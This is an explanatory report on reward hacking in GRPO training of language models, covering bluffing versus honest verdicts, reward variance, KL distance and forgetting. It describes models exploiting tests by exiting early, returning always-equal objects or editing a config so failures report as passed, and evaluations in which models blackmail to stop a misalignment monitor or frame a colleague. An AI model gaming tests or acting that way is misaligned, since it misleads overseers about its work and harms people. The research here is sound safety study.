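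### The race between bluffing and improvement

So far p has been fixed at its starting value, but training can raise it because the checker rewards valid attempts and rejects invalid ones. If p passes b/r while the model still makes attempts, honest verdicts start to earn more reward than bluffs, and honesty can recover. If attempts disappear first, GRPO has no honest verdicts left to reinforce. This is the race in the title of Bottman and Oblomkov's paper.

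A lottery control shows what happens without the improvement. In a lottery run, an honest verdict on an underivable goal earns r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's p, regardless of the checker. The average reward for such a verdict starts out the same as in a run with the checker, but better certificates don't increase it. The table gives each run's honesty at its last evaluation.

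| Starting model and pr/b | Steps | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 0.95 | 160 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Two levels, 0.93 | 100 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Three levels, 0.92 | 160 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0–0.2% in three runs |

At 0.95, all four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered. Their success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which lifted the current ratio to about 1.06. A success rate can also rise because a model stops attempting the problems it fails, so the researchers checked how often the starting model had succeeded on the same problems. Attempts late in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and improvement accounted for about 11 of those points.

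The lottery run at a ratio of 1.07 ended 87% honest, so random reward didn't destroy honesty by itself. At 0.80, runs collapsed even with the checker. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker avoided collapse and none with the lottery did (one-sided p = 0.015). Four of those five were at a ratio of 0.95, so the evidence is strongest just below the threshold, and it comes from only one task.

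Chance matters a great deal in that region. The two runs with the checker at 0.93 were about equally honest for the first 30 steps, but one ended at 76% and the other at 35%. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated the race with constants fitted to runs at other ratios and put the probability of survival there between 15% and 59%, depending on how they modelled the update. Before the runs on three-level proofs at 0.92 had finished, they recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the six runs survived.

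### Training generously, then cutting the payment

If a model can stay honest under a less generous reward once it has become more skilled, the order of training should matter. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a high r/b under the checker and cutting it once the model's success rate p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 after the cut. They trained the two-level model for 100 steps at pr/b = 3, then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95. By then p had risen to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep dip in honesty seen in runs that trained at 0.95 from the beginning.

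They also repeated the generous phase with the lottery. The resulting model was just as honest before the cut (98–100%) but no more skilled, with p = 0.76. After the same cut, and now with the checker, its honesty fell to 29% before ending at 83%. The two models entered the second phase with nearly equal honesty but different skill, and their honesty then changed very differently under the same reward, though there was only one run of each kind. The less skilled model recovered from an effective ratio of 0.93, which suggests that waiting for a ratio above 1 is cautious.

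The sharpened three-level model follows the same schedule because sharpening is a generous phase with b = 0. In its three later runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest, while the original model fell to between 4% and 15% under the same reward. All three runs started from the same sharpened model, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the sharpening.

### Does a collapsed model still know the answer?

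A model that calls every goal derivable might be bluffing, or it might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of goal apart. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They fitted the probe to the two-level model before reinforcement learning, where it was 99% accurate, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. In random pairs of one derivable and one underivable goal, the probe still scored the derivable goal higher 92–99% of the time, depending on the model.

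However, the probe's scores for underivable goals had shifted, so at its original cutoff it labelled 55–98% of them derivable, in line with the models' answers. The models still encoded the information needed to separate the two kinds of goal, so a loss of skill is unlikely to explain the collapse.

The researchers did not ask the collapsed models the same questions in a neutral setting, so we can't conclude that every bluff was a lie. The information a classifier extracts from a model may differ from what the model would report. The researchers also ran the probe only on Datalog models, so its results do not show what the collapsed code models represented.

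### When skill and value selection act together

Low skill and value selection can both explain the same decline. In the three-level runs at 0.92, low skill caused the selection. Honest verdicts earned less than bluffs because too many of their certificates failed, so honest verdicts became rarer. Either a higher p or a lower b could have prevented the decline. Because the decline required both low skill and selection, it makes little sense to divide its percentage points between them.

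Comparing models at equal final skill can hide the effect of skill earlier in training. The three runs with the checker ended with a success rate between 0.76 and 0.78, about the same as the sharpened model's 0.77 before its final training. They were 20–47% honest, while that sharpened model was 96.5% honest. The original model's low skill early in training had made bluffing rewarding, and its skill improved after most of the loss of honesty. Someone who matched the models on final skill alone would find an honesty gap of about 50 points or more and might wrongly conclude that skill had nothing to do with it. An experimenter therefore needs to measure skill from the start of training as well as at the end.

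In many coding environments, greater skill can't reverse the direction of selection. In SimHack's environment, for example, a correct solution and a working exploit earn the same reward, so r = b and the ratio pr/b equals p, which is below 1 for any model that sometimes fails. If the exploit always works, greater skill weakens the push towards it but doesn't reverse it. If the exploit works only with probability q, the comparison is between pr and qb. With equal rewards, a model that solves 60% of tasks would be pushed towards honest solving if its exploit worked 40% of the time, and towards the exploit if it worked 90% of the time.

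Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied an exploit whose reliability changed during training. They let Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B rewrite the function that tests their programs. Early cheating mostly failed because the models wrote tests that their own programs couldn't pass, so both turned to solving the problems. On medium and hard problems they rarely succeeded, and they soon went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, went back to cheating.

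The two models differ in more than skill, but in a second experiment Wu and Tang varied the reward for honest work within each model by capping the number of correct answers that could contribute to an update. With lower caps, the successful exploit appeared sooner in both models. Phi-4-mini's continued honesty on easier problems is harder to explain by rewards alone, since the print-statement exploit would have been rewarded every time. The model probably got enough reward from honest solutions that it rarely or never tried that exploit. If so, skill keeps a model honest by delaying its discovery of a reliable exploit, even when the exploit would bring more reward than honest work once found.

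Greater competence can also have the opposite effect. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models in text versions of simple grid environments that have a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Optimising the visible reward widened the gap between the two. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which led the models to settle on rewarded strategies before discovering safer ones. General ability is therefore a poor substitute for p, which measures only success at the honest action.

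### How far the threshold applies

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for 30 to 200 steps, on one synthetic logic task, one code task and school mathematics. They ran each code experiment with only one seed. Larger models may produce valid evidence more often, but they may also find better exploits, and the experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

The exact threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. The original algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation, but the researchers left out the division. They calculated that including it would move the threshold for the two-level model to about r = b, or pr/b = 0.77. A payment ratio of 1.2 would then favour honesty even before sharpening, and the reversal in the worked example would disappear. They did not test this prediction by training models with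 the division.

Finally, these experiments measure honesty by a single verdict on a single kind of problem. The researchers tested their models on new programs, logic problems and mathematics questions from the tasks used in training. They did not ask a model that had learned to bluff about Datalog to report a poverty rate or describe a product that had failed a safety test. The threshold can explain how a reward teaches a particular false claim, but there is no evidence yet that crossing it makes a model less honest about anything else.

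## Reward variance and the learning signal each run gets

Two runs with the same number of training steps can receive very different amounts of training signal, because a loophole changes how often rewards differ within a GRPO group. The run that gets more signal may lose more honesty simply because training changed the model more.

### Two versions of the advantage

Suppose a model writes n answers to one prompt, and the answers earn rewards r₁, …, rₙ with average r̄. In the simpler version of GRPO, which Bottman and Oblomkov used, the advantage of answer i is

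Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

The standard version, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) give in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also divides by the group's standard deviation s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, where s² = (1/n) × Σ(rⱼ − r̄)².

If every answer earns the same reward, all advantages are zero in both versions. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, a group in which a fraction m of the answers pass has s = √[m(1 − m)]. The table shows the resulting advantages for a group of 16 answers.

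| Answers that pass | Pass, undivided | Fail, undivided | Pass, divided by s | Fail, divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | −0.06 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.06 | −0.94 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

Division gives rare outcomes more weight. A lone success gets nearly four times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, but less than twice as much without division.

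### How often a group carries any signal

Let p be the probability that the current model passes a particular task. The variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. If the answers are independent, all n pass with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A group is informative if it contains both outcomes, which happens with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For groups of 16, this gives the following values. The last two columns show the sum of squared advantages in a group, averaged over all groups, which roughly measures how strongly training updates the model.

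| p | Reward variance | Informative groups | Push, undivided | Push, divided by s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 15% | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 81% | 1.35 | 13.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 3.75 | 16.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 15% | 0.15 | 2.4 |

Between p = 0.01 and p = 0.50, the push grows 25-fold without division and about sevenfold with it. Division reduces the imbalance, but a uniform group still gives no signal. Smaller groups are uniform more often. With eight answers per group, only 8% of groups are informative at p = 0.01 and 57% at p = 0.10.

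The formula applies to one task at a time, so an experimenter can't use the average reward across tasks in it. If a model passes half of its tasks every time and never passes the other half, its average reward is 0.5 and none of its groups are informative. If it passes each task half the time, the average is still 0.5, but nearly all of its groups are informative. Two runs can therefore have identical reward curves but get very different learning signals.

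### A burst in one arm and a trickle in the other

If the starting model solves each task in a hard set 1% of the time, about 15 of every 100 groups in the unhackable arm are informative at first, and 93% of those contain a single correct answer. The learning signal in this arm grows only as the model gets better at the tasks.

The hackable arm may also start with 15% of its groups informative. When 10% of its answers pass, usually through the exploit, 81% of groups are informative, and when half pass, nearly all are. The share falls back to 15% when 99% of answers pass, and to below 2% at 99.9%. The arm therefore gets most of its training signal while the exploit is spreading.

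On easier tasks the imbalance can reverse. An unhackable run that solves each task about half the time keeps getting a strong signal, while a hackable run that has found a reliable exploit soon gets almost none. Which run gets more signal in total depends on task difficulty and training length.

Jose and Stastny describe such a burst. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some models on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable. These models started hacking sooner, nearly all of them after 10–15 steps of a 24-step run. Jose and Stastny argue that starting earlier did not give the models more training in hacking, because each run gets "roughly one transition's worth" of hacking updates before its groups saturate. Misalignment in these runs stayed flat from saturation to the end of training. That timing fits the variance explanation and value selection equally well,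 because a uniform group can't favour exploits over honest attempts either.

Saturation doesn't always last. In some of their longer runs, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to near zero before the model learned to hack again, which they could not explain. A run like this passes through the middle range of success rates three times and gets a stronger learning signal each time. Some researchers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, even a group with identical rewards changes the model, because the penalty pulls it back towards its starting point.

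### Why experimenters choose hard problems

Researchers studying reward hacking need models that hack, and hard problems help produce them. Golechha and colleagues switched to a harder set of programming problems and filtered it until Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 5%. They report that this made hacking more consistent, especially in the more capable models.

The advantage formula may explain this. If one exploit appears among 15 failures, its advantage is 0.94, or 3.87 after dividing by the standard deviation. If it appears among eight honest solutions and seven failures, its advantage is 0.44, or 0.88 after dividing. Hard problems therefore give an early exploit a larger advantage and remove the honest solutions that would compete with it.

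The same choice deprives the unhackable arm of learning signal. If a model solved each problem 5% of the time, 56% of its groups of 16 attempts would be informative, but none would be if it always solved one problem in twenty and never solved the rest. Most of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained are probably smaller than Sonnet 4.5, and they may have solved even fewer problems.

When every program fails the tests, a second reward can still provide a learning signal, though an unintended one. Golechha and colleagues also reward answers for using the required thinking tags, with a quarter of the weight they give to passing the tests. Suppose all 16 programs fail and only one answer omits the tags. After dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as if 15 programs had passed and one had failed. The early updates in an unhackable run on very hard problems could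 therefore mostly reinforce formatting.

### Skipping and replacing uniform groups

Some training methods discard uniform groups. Golechha and colleagues skip updates for them and use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps drawing tasks until it has enough non-uniform groups. To collect 64 non-uniform groups of 16 answers each, it must sample about 431 groups at p = 0.01, 79 at p = 0.10 and 64 at p = 0.50.

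Dynamic sampling can give both arms the same number of informative groups per step, but their training still differs. At p = 0.01, almost every selected group has one success and 15 failures, while at p = 0.50 the outcomes are close to evenly split. Dynamic sampling also favours tasks the model sometimes passes. In the unhackable arm those are the easier problems, but in the hackable arm they may be any problems where the exploit sometimes works.

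The method also weakens the argument that training stops at saturation. At p = 0.99, the program keeps searching for the 15% of groups that contain a failure. When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lone failure in such a group has an advantage of −3.87. If that failure is an honest attempt, training continues to discourage honest attempts long after the reward curve has flattened.

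Skipping uniform groups without replacing them has a smaller effect. These groups contribute nothing to the reward signal, so leaving them out changes only the number of groups the update is averaged over. If 10 of 64 groups are informative, averaging over all 64 makes the update about a sixth as large as averaging over those 10 alone. Two labs that both report using GRPO may therefore give their unhackable arms quite different amounts of training.

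### Variance and the speed of learning

The best evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy comes from reward models, which are models trained to score answers in place of human judges. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give them nearly equal scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with such a reward model is slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards for the starting model's answers to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts.

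If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Moving from p = 0.50 to p = 0.01 on every task reduces the variance by a factor of 25, which makes the minimum time about three times longer. The real slowdown could be much larger, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a high-quality reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models, which ranked 59–66% of pairs of the language model's answers correctly and had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. They also compressed the true reward, which kept its ranking perfect but cut its variance to 0.111. Training on this compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised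 the true reward more than training on the uncompressed true reward did.

Across the rewards tested, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but that model was inaccurate, and the gain did not lead to a higher true reward.

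These experiments used graded preferences instead of pass-or-fail tests, and they did not measure honesty. The main ones also used RLOO, which, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. That division magnifies the small differences in a compressed reward, so compression should slow GRPO less. It doesn't help with the uniform groups that pass-or-fail tests can produce, because those groups contain no differences to magnify.

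### What random rewards can teach

Random rewards vary but carry no information about which answers are better, so they should isolate the effect of variance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also led to large gains, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the model learned nothing because all answers in each group received the same reward.

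Random reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even though each answer's expected advantage was zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of training can reinforce a token. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that this favours habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while reasoning, although it can't run the code, and its answers are more accurate when they include it. Random reward raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models lacked this useful habit, and random reward mostly failed to improve them.

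Later papers dispute both the gains and the mechanism. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the effect to benchmark problems in the model's pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, it found steady gains only from accurate rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect inside Qwen2.5 and identified middle layers that trigger retrieval of memorised solutions.

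Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the cause of the gain from random reward. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off. This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping, which did not reproduce the gain over 650 steps and varied widely between seeds. Chen and colleagues also found gains in a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and propose that strong models benefit because random reward misdirects less of their training. However, their calculation only shows that a strong model has less correct signal to lose. The average push towards correct answers is still zero at every level of accuracy, so the calculation explains why a strong model suffers little harm better than it explains why the model improves.

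In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more carefully selected data. With answers from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points on synthetic arithmetic and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

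Reward variance was identical within each pair, so it can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. The results also varied greatly between runs. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. An experimenter who tried random reward with two or three seeds could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

If random reward can strengthen a habit such as writing code, it might also strengthen or weaken candour. These papers measured accuracy, so they don't show whether it does. Bottman and Oblomkov's lottery control comes closer to testing this, but it still gave a guaranteed reward for bluffing.

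### Size and direction

A simple approximation separates the two things that an honesty gap needs. For each answer i in a group, let hᵢ be the change in the honesty score that would follow from reinforcing that answer by one unit. After a small update without division by the standard deviation, the change in honesty is proportional to

(1/n) × ΣAᵢhᵢ = ρ × s × s_h.

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewards, s_h is the standard deviation of the hᵢ, and ρ is the correlation between an answer's reward and its effect on honesty. The sign of ρ determines whether honesty rises or falls. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards removes s from the formula for informative groups, but uniform groups still contribute nothing.

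Suppose ρ is −0.1 in both arms, perhaps because even honest coding practice rewards confident answers. If s_h is also the same but p is 0.50 in one arm and 0.01 in the other, honesty falls about five times as fast per step in the first arm. The difference in reward variance causes this gap, even though the loophole didn't change which dispositions the reward favours. Under value selection, by contrast, the loophole makes ρ more negative, because exploits earn reward and reinforcing them weakens honesty.

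To a first approximation, if ρ is zero, larger reward differences make honesty vary more between runs but don't lower its average, so variance alone can't explain a consistent fall across many runs. The approximation ignores clipping and the effects of large or repeated steps, which could shift the average. A model that starts out almost perfectly honest also has more room to get worse than to get better, so accumulated random changes could lower its score.

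### What each arm should log

An experimenter can check for unequal signals by recording four quantities at every step, separately for each run.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average over all sampled answers, before discarding any groups | When the exploit or a real skill starts to spread |
| Within-group variance | Calculate s² for each group, then average over groups | How much the rewards differ where GRPO can use the difference |
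| Share of informative groups | Divide the number of groups with unequal rewards by the number sampled | How often the arm receives any signal from the reward |
| Gradient norm | Measure the length of the gradient, the proposed change to the parameters, before any limit on its size | How strongly the whole training objective pushes the model |

The variance has to be measured within groups. If a model always passes half its tasks and never passes the rest, the variance over all answers is 0.25, but the variance within each group is zero. When tests and formatting have separate rewards, the log needs the first three quantities for each reward. With dynamic sampling, the log should also include the number of groups drawn to fill each batch.

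The gradient norm can reveal problems that don't show up in the rewards. Chen and colleagues trained their distilled Llama model on random rewards without clipping, and its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply, although the share of responses rewarded had stayed at one half throughout. The gradient norm is still an imperfect measure of how much the model changes, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each step according to the size of recent gradients.

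The experimenter can use these logs to check whether and when the arms received similar signals. If honesty falls mainly during a burst in the hackable arm, variance and value selection both remain possible explanations. If the two arms have similar variances, informative shares and gradient norms throughout, a difference in signal strength is unlikely to explain the honesty gap. Where the logs differ, the experimenter can intervene directly, for example by assigning rewards in one run according to those recorded in another.

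## Effective training: how far each run moves from its starting model

Rewards and gradients show how strongly training pushes a model, but not how far the model ends up from where it started. Under the effective-training explanation, the run that ends further from its starting model loses more honesty.

### Equal steps, unequal change

To calculate the KL distance for one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and let π(y) be the trained model's. Then

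KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) × ln[π₀(y)/π(y)],

where the sum covers all possible answers. The distance is zero if the models agree, and it grows when training makes the starting model's usual answers rare.

A change in the pass rate implies a minimum distance. If training moves the pass rate on a task from p₀ to p, the KL distance is at least

p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln[(1 − p₀)/(1 − p)].

Suppose both arms start with a pass rate of 1% on a hard task. In the hackable arm, an exploit raises the pass rate to 99%, which requires the model to move a distance of at least 4.5. In the unhackable arm, the pass rate rises to 5%, which requires a distance of only 0.02. If training on an easier task raises the pass rate from 50% to 90% without an exploit, the minimum distance is 0.51. The actual distances can be larger, since training may also change the length or tone of answers without affecting whether they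 pass.

By the time the hackable run saturates and its model nearly stops changing, the unhackable run on the hard task has barely moved from its starting model. A comparison at step 100 is therefore between a heavily trained model and one that is almost untrained.

The same problem affects comparisons within the hackable arm. Jose and Stastny found that misalignment rose as models learned to hack but did not rise in runs that never learned to. But the test cases in their hackable environment are wrong, so a run that doesn't hack there earns almost no reward and hardly changes the model. Its stable misalignment score fits both value selection and the view that a model's alignment can't get worse until training changes the model.

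### What the yardsticks miss

| Yardstick | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the model | A saturated run keeps taking steps that change very little |
| Tokens | Text generated during training | Text in uniform groups teaches nothing, and exploits may be much shorter than solutions |
| Informative groups | Groups with unequal rewards | Groups differ in how strongly, and in which direction, they push the model |
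| KL distance | Change in output probabilities on a chosen set of prompts | Changes on other prompts, and any movement that later training reversed |

Matching the arms by tokens instead of steps works poorly when one of the behaviours is a program that exits on its first line. If the hackable arm writes shorter answers, it gets more updates from the same number of tokens.

Counting informative groups measures effective training more closely. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method of that name, reports that the number of problems a model solved in every attempt kept rising during training. Those problems contribute nothing to the update, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch contributed, even though the batch size stayed the same.

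Equal numbers of informative groups still don't guarantee equal training, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues. A wrong answer contributes only if at least one other answer in its group is right. With 16 answers and a pass rate of 1%, that happens about 14% of the time, so keeping only informative groups multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by about seven. A right answer nearly always has a wrong one in its group, so its average advantage hardly changes. The paper concludes that on hard problems the model mostly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has already produced, without strengthening the rare right ones. This may overstate the imbalance, because the advantages within each group still sum to zero. Filtering increases the size of the average advantage more for wrong answers than for right ones, but the total weight on right answers still equals the total weight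 on wrong ones.

KL distance is the most useful of the four measures because it measures the result of training rather than the inputs. However, it compares only the starting and final models and doesn't capture the changes in between. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model learned to hack, collapsed and learned to hack again. Such a model may have changed far more during training than its final KL distance suggests.

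Two runs can also differ in how much their direction of movement changes during training, which a single distance measurement would not capture. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the dominant direction of parameter change at steps 20 and 80. The average similarity between the two directions was around 0.8 in nearly all parts of the network in a run without hacking, and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run.

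The KL also depends on the order of the two models in the formula. If the hackable run's pass rate goes from 99% to 99.9%, the minimum for KL(π₀‖π) rises from 4.5 to 6.8, while the minimum for KL(π‖π₀) rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. KL(π₀‖π) rises more because the starting model failed 99% of the time, and the trained model now fails a tenth as often as it did before the increase. Papers that report "the KL" without giving its direction are hard to compare.

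### Does distance predict what a model loses?

The best evidence that distance matters comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of hyperparameter settings for each method. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

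At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept their old abilities almost intact, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. A single curve relating forgetting to KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task, fitted both methods and explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

To test other explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller task. They trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the clothing. The table shows the share of variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic function of each measure.

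| Measure of change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) | 96% |
| KL(π‖π₀) | 93% |
| Total variation, another distance between output probabilities | 80% |
| Change in parameters, three versions | 34–58% |
| Change in internal activations, two versions | 52–55% |

They then changed the distance while keeping the training method fixed. Many labellings are correct in this task, since any even digit counts as a right answer for an even image. When they fine-tuned the network on the correct labelling closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because fine-tuning on labels usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but caused less when the labels were close to the network's original outputs.

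Their theory explains why reinforcement learning usually stays close to the starting model. Training can only reinforce answers the model already produces, so under idealised conditions it leads to the nearest model that always earns full reward. A loophole adds more rewarded answers and can shorten the distance to full reward. If 1% of the starting model's answers pass honestly, the shortest distance to a perfect pass rate, measured as KL(π‖π₀), is ln 100, or 4.6. If exploits raise the starting pass rate to 10%, the distance is ln 10, or 2.3. The hackable arm then has less distance to cover, but it is much more likely to reach full reward. Which arm moves further therefore depends on how much progress the unhackable arm makes, and has to be measured.

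These results give the effective-training explanation some support, but if ordinary GRPO barely affects unrelated benchmarks, it's less obvious that it would damage honesty. However, TruthfulQA was only one of the six benchmarks, and it doesn't test whether a model lies under pressure. The language-model curve also covers both training methods, including fine-tuned models that moved far from their starting models. Two GRPO arms may be close together at the low end of the curve, where distance predicts much less.

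### Where the prediction weakens

Later studies found a weaker relation between KL distance and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) estimated KL distance from 100 evaluation examples and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. KL distance therefore accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger distance did not always go with more forgetting.

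*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the claim on models with seven and eight billion parameters that were learning new facts. Models that moved further forgot more on one dataset, but on another the correlation between distance moved and forgetting was often negative. Neither result is firm, because each correlation uses only six trained models and would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

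Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer an explanation for such failures. They trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent reasoning tasks, and found that reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. A penalty on KL distance did not prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. The penalty measures distance on the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier tasks. Distance on the current task is a good guide to those changes only if the tasks are similar.

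They also prove a limit on the loss. For an earlier task whose scores span a range B, with answers of at most H tokens,

change in average score ≤ B × √(H × D/2),

where D is the average KL distance per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts and the old model's own answers. If an honesty score runs from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 100 tokens, a distance of 0.0002 per token allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. At 0.02 per token, the limit is 100 points and rules nothing out. A tiny distance on the right prompts can therefore exclude a large loss of honesty, but a larger one doesn't show that any loss occurred.

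Experimenters can report two KL distances from the starting model for each run, one measured on coding prompts and one on ordinary questions that give the model no incentive to lie. Coding prompts alone are not enough, because a coding exercise has little in common with a question about the poverty rate. If distance is measured on the honesty test itself, a model that has started lying gives different answers there, so its distance already includes the effect under study. Matching two arms on that distance would remove part of the honesty gap before they are compared. Ordinary questions avoid most of this problem.

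### A replication and its drifting baseline

A replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic had reported that models which learned to hack in its own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. The replication used four open models: Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models could cheat by exiting before the tests ran, returning an object that compares as equal to everything, or using a configuration file to change the reported test outcome to "passed".

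In the prompted setting, the models learned about these exploits from the training prompt, which described them but included a request not to use them. In the document setting, the researchers first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic articles that described the exploits, and the training prompt didn't mention them. A configuration error produced a third set of runs that used both the articles and the prompt describing the exploits.

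The table covers the prompted runs with the most egregious misalignment, every document-setting run that learned to hack, and some runs with both. In the monitor test, the model can use blackmail to stop its company from introducing a system that detects misalignment. In the colleague test, it can frame a human trader to expand its own role. The value β is the strength of the penalty on KL distance.

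| Setting | Model and run | Overall score | Monitor test | Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, β = 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, β = 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS-20B, β = 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B, β = 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
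| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 10.1% | 2% | 44% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 14.8% | 3% | 71% |
| Both | GPT-OSS-20B, seed 2 | 2.3% | 14% | 0% |
| Both | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 5.6% | 3% | 16% |

The overall score also includes two sets of questions on which these models rarely gave misaligned answers. It equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because two tests the researchers dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every score by half without changing the ranking. Most of the Olmo models' scores come from the colleague test, which involves inventing evidence against someone. This test comes closer to measuring dishonesty than many misalignment tests do, but it doesn't compare the model's claims with its beliefs.

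The two seeds of Olmo 7B in the document setting differ by 26 percentage points on the colleague test. They started from the same kind of model and trained in the same environment, so chance alone can produce large differences between single runs.

A high score after training can reflect the starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning or hacking, and only the difference from a suitable baseline helps to isolate hacking. In the document setting, Olmo 7B's no-hack baseline drifted slightly towards misalignment, although it had no working exploit. Seed 1's increase over that baseline is therefore less clearly significant, even though this run has one of the highest scores in the study. Olmo 32B scored only about half as high, but its increase over its own baseline was significant.

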